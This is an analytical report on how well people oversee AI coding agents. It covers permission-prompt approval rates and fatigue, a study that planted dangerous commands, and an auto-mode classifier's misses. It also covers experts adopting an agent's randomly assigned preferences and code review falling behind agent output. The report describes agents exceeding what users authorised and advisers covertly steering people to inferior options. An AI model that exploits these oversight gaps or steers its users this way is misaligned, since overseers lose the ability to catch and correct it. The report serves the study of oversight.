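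In the researchers' statistical model, each additional screen with the same design lowered the odds of rejecting a forbidden app by about 2.7%. Over 70 screens, the odds fall to less than a sixth of their original value. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds.

Some warnings remain useful despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded responses to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored only 9–23% of warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, depending on the browser and the type of threat. These warnings were almost always correct. But users ignored 70.2% of Chrome's warnings that it could not verify a site's identity, which is often caused by a badly configured server rather than an attack. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) asked over 6,000 people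 for their reasons just after they had responded to a real warning. The reasons varied with the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated.

People can therefore go on heeding warnings that are rare and usually right. An agent's permission prompts are frequent and usually unnecessary.

### What users of coding agents approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. When the agent presented plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

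Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. Claude Code lets them write an allow-rule, which permits every command that matches a pattern. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. At some point, 62% of users had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

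*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of file problems and links 80 of them (28%) to users who had let an agent act without asking. According to the paper, these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The count does not show that switching prompts off causes more accidents. If a quarter of all sessions ran without prompts, they would account for a similar share of the reports even if prompts prevented nothing.

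Of the 107 developers who answered the permission questions in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of working faster.

Developers who review code carefully can still fall into this habit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secret files. Of these users, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review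 can't fully make up for careless approval, because a command that deletes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

These surveys and approval rates don't show how many dangerous commands people let through. To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

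The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind its auto mode, an AI system that decides whether to block an agent's actions. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
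| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People added very little to the classifier. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone (0.6 percentage points). People refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least likely to help where the classifier failed. The 5% is a rough estimate because it is based on just those six refusals.

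Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If the research company chose at random when to show that command, the drop reflects how long people had been answering prompts. Otherwise, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing was chosen.

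Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had kept refusing 17% of the commands, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143, removing 36 of the 910 mistaken approvals, or 4%. Most testers missed the command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit from earlier work with similar tools, which the study did not measure.

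Older research makes the low detection rate less surprising. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which people quickly clicked through the same dialog many times before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to about a third.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing to lose, since the computer wasn't theirs and held none of their work. Earlier studies of browser warnings suggest that this made them less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory experiment in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to ignore a warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants continued past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers would therefore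 probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own machines. However, the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. It had decided what counts as dangerous for the classifier, so the test commands may have suited the classifier. An independent group could check this by choosing its own commands, including some that are dangerous only in context.

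Anthropic also did not report how often the testers in this study refused safe prompts, so the testers' sensitivity is unknown. Anthropic had published a false-alarm rate for the classifier from a separate test, in which the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff.

A smaller experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both catches and false alarms. People from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 people who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and refused 5.9% of the necessary ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. If Anthropic's testers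 refused 3% of safe prompts, as ordinary users of Claude Code do, their sensitivity was about 0.8.

Yan's participants seem to have judged better than professional testers despite having no technical background. But their task was easier, because the prompts described each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions went beyond the request. The kinds of mistake also differ. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which does little harm, while only seven let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

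### How much an approval proves

The testers' approval rate for dangerous commands makes it possible to estimate what a single approval is worth. By Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous | approved) = P(dangerous) × P(approved | dangerous) / P(approved)

The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code users approve 97% of all prompts. At these rates, if 10 in every 1,000 proposed commands were dangerous, about 8.9 in every 1,000 approved commands would be too (10 × 0.864 / 0.97), a reduction of only about 11%.

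When people approve nearly every command, a refusal is much more informative than an approval. With the same figures, a refusal multiplies the probability that a command is dangerous by 13.6 / 3, or about 4.5, so about 45 in every 1,000 refused commands would be dangerous.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines data from testers in an artificial environment with data from users doing real work. If real users caught half of all dangerous commands, their approval would cut the risk by nearly half, but they would still let through five of the ten dangerous commands in every 1,000.

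Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

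The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and 24 in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions but 1,000 auto sessions, perhaps because they also flagged dangerous attempts that the classifier had blocked, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Some of the harm in manual sessions may have come from broad allow-rules, which auto mode sets aside, rather than from careless clicks. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study, but it doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevents.

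### Fatigue, rare danger or unreadable commands

People may approve a dangerous command because of approval fatigue, but they may also have sensibly decided that reading every prompt isn't worth the time, or have read the command without understanding it. These problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts could help someone who is tired, but not someone who can't tell what a command does.

There is a strong case for approving prompts without reading them carefully when danger is rare. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a careful reader catches 90% of the dangerous ones. Catching one then takes about three hours of reading. That isn't worth the time if the damage takes ten minutes to repair, but it is if the command would destroy a company's only copy of its customer records. The browser data fit this account, since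 people mostly heeded the warnings that were nearly always right.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game, who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew to look for them. They caught 88% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete every file on the computer. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of commands that were also meant to be clearly dangerous. The players were a self-selected group playing for points, but the gap is so large that the testers probably missed the commands mainly because they weren't expecting danger, rather than because they couldn't read them.

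Understanding mattered more when the danger was less obvious. The threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `python3 setup.py`, it runs a script that the prompt doesn't show, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log displayed the script just above the prompt, so players could have found the threat by reading a few lines. Players missed the three threats hidden behind familiar script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. They also blocked a harmless command to clear old build files 45% of the time, probably because it looked like the destructive ones. Many players seem to have judged commands by how alarming they looked.

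Sensible inattention doesn't explain everything either, because Wu and colleagues found less careful review among developers with more at stake. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some of these developers may have had other safeguards, such as a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage, but there is no sign in the survey that worrying about the risks makes people read prompts.

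Vance's field experiment is the best evidence for habituation, because it largely rules out the other two explanations. The students knew which permissions were forbidden, and more than a third of the screens they saw contained one. They still got worse at rejecting those permissions, and changing only the screens' appearance slowed the decline.

Fatigue may not be the only problem, because showing people fewer prompts doesn't always improve their decisions. In Yan's experiment, another 44 people used an AI filter that automatically approved eight necessary actions and left them to judge the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who judged all 18 actions. Perhaps they assumed that the filter had already dealt with anything serious. But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much, so the experiment doesn't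 show whether a filter would help someone who sees hundreds.

A third group of 35 people in the same study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but wanting to be asked did not make them more likely to refuse. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% among the people who had set no rules. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the third group saw only the actions that their rules had left open, and Yan recruited some of these people later.

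People probably pay little attention to agents' permission prompts mainly because danger is rare, and repetition lowers their attention further over time. When they approve a command without looking at it, their approval doesn't show whether they could have understood it. Unreadable commands limit what even an attentive person can catch, so someone may look carefully and still have no basis for saying yes.

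### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, 13 times the rate at which they reject commands. Their 97% approval rate for commands is therefore unlikely to come from a general deference to AI.

Plans differ from commands in several ways that could each explain the gap. An agent usually presents one plan before a long stretch of work, so the request is less repetitive and comes at a natural pause. The plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user is the best judge of whether it is what they wanted. Plans are probably also wrong more often than individual commands are dangerous. Because these differences occur together, the comparison can't separate fatigue from the other explanations.

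It may also take less alarm to reject a plan than to refuse a command. A user can reject a safe plan because they want a different design or have thought of something to add. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that developers mostly watch for mismatches with what they want. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

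The rejection rate therefore suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they understand them. Like an approval rate, it doesn't show whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones. A user might reject a sound plan over taste and then accept one with a serious security flaw. To test understanding, researchers would have to plant flaws in some plans, as Anthropic did with commands, and count how many people catch them.

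One result from the survey suggests that having something concrete to inspect helps. Developers who look at diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review. Those four included destructive commands and changes to live systems. This is only a correlation, and people who inspect diffs may be more cautious to begin with.

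### Handing the decision to a classifier

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which Claude Code usually acts without asking the person for permission. On 14 August 2026 the company began making this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check, and a classifier judges the rest. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the person.

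The classifier first applies a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs on the side of blocking. A slower step then reasons about the actions the filter flagged and clears most of the false alarms. Both steps see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. Human approvers face this risk whenever they read an agent's summary.

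The classifier doesn't get into the habit of approving commands, and in the controlled study it blocked as many late in a session as early on. But when Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the risky actions, partly because many of them were file edits that the classifier never checks.

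In auto mode, the user no longer approves each command. Their original instruction serves as approval for any command the classifier treats as part of it. A user who types "clean up the PR" may understand their own request and still not know that it could cover overwriting the commit history.

In March, Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the controlled study, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command even early in the session, which gives little reason to expect that an ordinary permission prompt would get people to review such changes.

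Another approach is to train a system to predict what each user would approve. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an agent could share in various situations, and built a model that predicted their answers with 85.1% accuracy. The participants were answering questions about their preferences, so their answers were reasonable training data. Clicks on everyday permission prompts are a worse source. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and a system trained on them would learn to approve almost everything.

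## Experts who adopt an agent's choices as their own

People who click through permission prompts often haven't looked at what they approve. An expert who spends an hour on an analysis with an agent, reads its output and signs the result seems to be in a much better position. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the coding and calculation in such work while the expert still makes the important decisions.

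Usage data seem to support this assumption. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to examine about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It credited users with about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude with about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. But a transcript can't show whether the user would have decided differently if the agent had held a different opinion.

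### A coin flip behind each choice

In the paper *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. All of them had passed a test on the subject, and 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Just under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to a German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

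The participants analysed synthetic data about a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had offered its members a voluntary advisory service, and about 40% had signed up. Its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or discontinue it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth expanding, but the board hadn't defined productivity. Participants worked with Claude Code for about an hour and had to make four analytical decisions before their final recommendation.

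| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Change over time in enrolled farms against change in the others (difference-in-differences), or a direct comparison adjusted for known differences |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by production |
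| What to recommend | Roll out, or discontinue |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent was instructed to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the instructions.

Both options were defensible each time, but the choice between them could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, and yield per hectare rose by 6% while yield per unit of cost rose by only 1%. Two analysts could both calculate correctly, yet the one who used yield per hectare would recommend rolling the service out and the one who used yield per unit of cost would recommend ending it.

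### How often people followed the agent

Participants chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other one (86% minus 14%). If nobody reacted against the agent's opinion, 72% of the decisions would have gone the other way had the coin flip given the agent the opposite opinion. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent happened to favour that choice half the time.

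The researchers had registered four estimates in a published analysis plan. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's side had no effect.

| What the agent's side might change | Effect, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
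| Recommending a policy that one's own estimate contradicts | +23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation is unclear. The 17-point difference (p = 0.069) corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +35 points, so the effect could be zero or large. The third estimate is even less certain, with an interval from about −5 to +51.

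The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore approach the recommendation with an open mind and still make the one the coin flips predicted.

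Participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% when it agreed. The agent had stated its side first in 77% of decisions, so the 60% is probably based on a few dozen disagreements at most. That makes the exact rate uncertain, but the p-value was below 0.001, which implies that the effect was probably at least 20 percentage points.

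Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering late weakens the protection against choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result. That would matter for a borderline finding, but it would be hard to produce a 72-point effect through the choice of analysis.

A more important limit is that the trial had no randomly assigned group whose agent took no side or argued for both. It shows how far people follow an agent instructed to argue for one option, and an ordinary agent may argue less firmly. But ordinary agents also favor certain options. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

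Such consistent preferences make agreement between experts less informative. Two analysts who choose at random on the four analytical decisions will make the same four choices 6% of the time. If both follow the same agent's preference 86% of the time on each decision, they will match on all four 33% of the time. A manager who compared their reports could easily mistake the match for independent confirmation. According to IT之家's report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the researchers warn that teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

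### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, unlike the raters in earlier experiments who justified choices they had never made. More than half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had set the agent's opinions in advance. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

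The ownership rating is partly justified because it concerned the recommendation. The agent's direct influence on the recommendation was unclear, and an analyst who went from an estimate to a recommendation took that step themselves. The rating is little evidence of who made the choices behind the estimate, most of which followed the agent.

The repeated arguments also may not have come from the agent, because each option has only a few standard arguments in its favour. An analyst working alone might well say that difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between farms. Without a group whose agent took no side, it's hard to know how many participants would have given the same reasons on their own. The nearly verbatim repetitions are better evidence that the reasons came from the agent.

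Leaving out the AI agent also does not amount to hiding it. The analysts had to justify their choices, and professionals usually do that with technical reasons rather than by naming whoever suggested them. In an older experiment described by The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as much as it influenced the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgment. The analysts merely didn't mention the AI agent, which is weaker evidence of self-deception than denying an influence, as most of the estate agents did.

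Anyone who relies on the analyst's report still can't tell from the justification whether the analyst weighed both options or repeated the only argument they had heard. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a commentary on the trial, the data scientist Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the alternatives might change the conclusions. This ability is close to comprehension as defined in this report, but the trial did not test whether participants had it.

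### Persuasion, going along and not knowing the alternative

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along with the agent. Participants may also have known too little about the other option to make a real choice.

The best evidence for persuasion is that people changed their minds after hearing the agent's case and later repeated its arguments. The agent argued openly and honestly, and participants could check what it told them. The researchers hid only the coin flip. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called the result a classic case of subconscious manipulation, but that description doesn't fit the trial well.

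But an agent that had chosen the other option would often have persuaded the same person to choose it too. A juror who hears only the prosecution may have good reasons for a guilty verdict, but hasn't weighed them against the defense's case. Participants were in a similar position, since the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. If persuasion explains the result, their approval shows that they found the agent's argument sound, but not that they found it better than the argument for the alternative.

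Other participants probably went along with the agent. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That can be sensible when both options are defensible and the choice won't harm any real farmers. The agent was also good at the technical work, and someone who sees an agent write correct code for an hour may start to trust its opinions as well. According to IT之家, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The second figure comes from only 11 people, who had chosen to work without AI, so it can't show how much the agent improved the work.

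Silent acceptance can't explain the whole effect, though, because participants often followed the agent also when they engaged with a decision. Even if they followed it every time they took no position and asked nothing, they must have followed it in about three-quarters of the remaining decisions to reach 86% overall.

Participants may have engaged without understanding how the options differed. They had passed a test of causal inference, so most of them presumably knew what difference-in-differences does, but choosing it for this cooperative required more than that. The method is misleading if the enrolled farms were already improving faster than the others before they signed up, while a direct comparison is misleading if the enrolled farms differ in ways the data don't record, such as the farmer's ambition. Someone who understood the choice could say which problem was more likely here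 and what in the data would reveal it.

Participants were new to agriculture and usually heard only one side, so gaps in their understanding are plausible. But the trial provides no direct evidence of such gaps, because it didn't have participants argue for the rejected option without help. Their accurate recall doesn't rule out gaps, since people can remember choosing difference-in-differences without being able to say when it would give the wrong answer.

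Differences between participants might have helped separate these explanations. More experienced participants should have followed the agent less if lack of knowledge was the reason, and more trusting participants should have followed it more if the reason was trust in AI. IT之家 reports that the effect did not reliably vary with experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. However, with only 50 participants and nearly all decisions going the agent's way, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference.

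### Feeling that one understands

Research on everyday objects helps explain why people can feel sure of a choice they couldn't defend. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how each one works and rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this tendency to overrate one's ability to explain things the illusion of explanatory depth.

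People overrated themselves much less when the questions concerned facts, procedures or the plots of films. They can judge fairly well whether they know a fact, such as which method an analyst used in the trial. But they tend to discover gaps in an explanation, such as why that method suits the data, only when they try to give it.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people overestimate their understanding of a device partly because they mistake what they can work out while looking at it for knowledge they carry in their heads. An agent's explanation on the screen could have the same effect, because a reader who follows every sentence may assume they could reproduce the reasoning later.

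*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) tested whether people overestimate how well they understand a model from explanations of its individual predictions. The explanations showed how much each factor had raised or lowered the result, and participants without technical training used them to work out how the model behaved in general. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it, both in a supervised study with 40 people and in an online study with 107. Novices, at least, therefore overestimate how well they understand a model after seeing such explanations. Experts might judge their own understanding more accurately, or they might mistake familiarity with the terms for understanding of the argument.

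Anthropic ran another experiment to measure what programmers learned while building two features with Trio, a programming library whose concepts they had to understand to do the task. Some had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) reports that the 52 participants were junior engineers and that those with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz. The group with AI wasn't significantly more productive.

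How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose their own approach, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been better learners to begin with. Still, someone who looked only at a finished program would not have known which group its author belonged to, and could have missed the difference in understanding that the quiz showed.

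### Agreeing with advice for different reasons

A person can also accept a recommendation without accepting the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated recommendations from reasons by building three AI advisers for each of 121 participants. A questionnaire first measured what each participant valued. The advisers then responded to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation.

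For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows that you care. A second also recommended going, but argued that it would strengthen your reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself. Participants saw all three replies side by side and chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

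| Adviser's recommendation | Adviser's reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's values | Match | 31% |
| Matches the person's values | Do not match | 29% |
| Opposes the person's values | Match | 40% |

When two advisers both recommended the option that suited a participant's values, their reasons made no detectable difference to which adviser the participant preferred. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +7 percentage points, so a small effect is possible. A developer who recorded only which of these two advisers people chose would learn almost nothing about whose reasons they accepted.

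Participants most often chose the adviser that appealed to their own values but argued for the opposite of their preferred decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may look to advice for an alternative they hadn't considered. If so, the analysts' failure to ask for alternatives is weaker evidence that they lacked interest, since they usually saw only one argument, while Park's participants saw all of them. But the comparison is loose because Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser that was supposed to oppose them.

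Participants were also more willing to consult an adviser than to let it act for them. When they next considered six new situations, such as apologising to someone or screening job candidates, they declined to consult any adviser in 12% of cases but declined to let any adviser act in 38%. The study measured hypothetical preferences rather than understanding, so it can't show whether people had grasped the reasons they liked. It does show that people's approval of advice is poor evidence that they consent to the actions an agent might base on it.

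### What expertise protects against

In the analysts' trial, both options were defensible, so following the agent never led to a wrong choice. Other experiments show that people also follow AI towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people faced ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some consulted an adviser that was secretly instructed to promote an inferior option, and another version of this adviser also used established influence techniques.

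The two misleading advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. Yet in the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The participants were not experts judging work in their own field, so the study can't show how well a specialist would have resisted. But it does show that this kind of influence can occur even when one option is better than the other.

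Expertise can help when an agent's work contains errors. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent for a data-science hiring assessment. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though they finished less of the assessment as a result. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some experts will give up speed to check the agent's work.

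That kind of checking would have missed the agent's influence on the analysts. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors won't find a problem in a defensible choice. Approval from an expert who is good at catching mistakes can therefore be good evidence that the code is correct, but it is little evidence of who chose the question the code answers.

Skill does not always protect experts from an automated aid's errors. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result suggests that even the best experts may perform worse with an automated aid.

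Large-scale usage data are more favourable to expertise. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, 15% of sessions with apparent novices succeeded with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or above. An AI model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The analysis also didn't test whether users understood the result.

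Experts also had much more output to understand, because each of their instructions typically led Claude to take 12 actions and write about 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Their knowledge may help them judge each part better, but it also leads them to ask for more than they may have time to judge.

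## Signing off more work than anyone can read

Even an expert who can judge any single piece of an agent's work may not have time to judge all of it. Suppose a developer spends three hours a day reviewing colleagues' code and needs 20 minutes to understand one change, so they can understand nine a day. Their colleagues then start using agents and submit 27. No single change has become harder to understand, but the developer can now understand at most a third of them:

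share understood ≤ time available / (number of items × time needed per item)

The developer can leave 18 changes waiting, approve 18 unread, or give each of the 27 less than seven minutes. Only the first option lets the developer understand every change they approve, but it delays everyone else's work. Approval fatigue makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it, because even a developer who stayed alert all day would run out of time.

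### Who does the work at AI companies

The leading AI companies now face this problem in building AI itself. According to the companies' own figures, which Bodkin and colleagues collected, AI writes 75% of new code at Google and about 80% at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged by May 2026. Google adds that its engineers approve the code, so approval there has kept up with the volume, though the engineers' understanding may not have.

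Code share doesn't show who made the decisions. Anthropic has also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At this level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, and the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. One researcher could correct an agent by telling it that a test score looks too low, without knowing what the code does, while another might study every line. The 26% therefore measures how much of the work people now only supervise and approve, not how many of those approvals were uninformed.

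Some employees say they no longer follow the work closely. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. These are individual accounts, and neither company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what they approve.

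The gap can also grow over time. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "cognitive debt" for what developers take on when AI speeds up their work so much that they lose their mental model of the software. Willison (2026) reports Geoffrey Litt's argument that people need to understand the code well enough to keep taking part in the work. A developer who approves one change without understanding it is less able to judge the next, which may depend on it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews and other research, describes a similar pattern. As agents prove useful, people review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

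### Fewer comments on more code

To see whether review is keeping up, Bodkin and colleagues analysed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before they join the shared code. They detected AI use from traces such as a coding tool's signature. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests had such traces, but the true share is higher because many tools leave none.

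The 337 regular contributors in the study submitted a median of 17,700 changed lines of code a quarter, up from about 6,300. Output also more than doubled among contributors with no detected AI use, so either AI isn't the only cause or the study missed much of their AI use.

About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use received a review from someone other than the author, roughly the same as in 2024. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted repositories by number of active contributors. The number of comments human reviewers left per thousand changed lines did fall sharply. The table covers pull requests that a person reviewed, and its last two rows are derived from the study's monthly counts.

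| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
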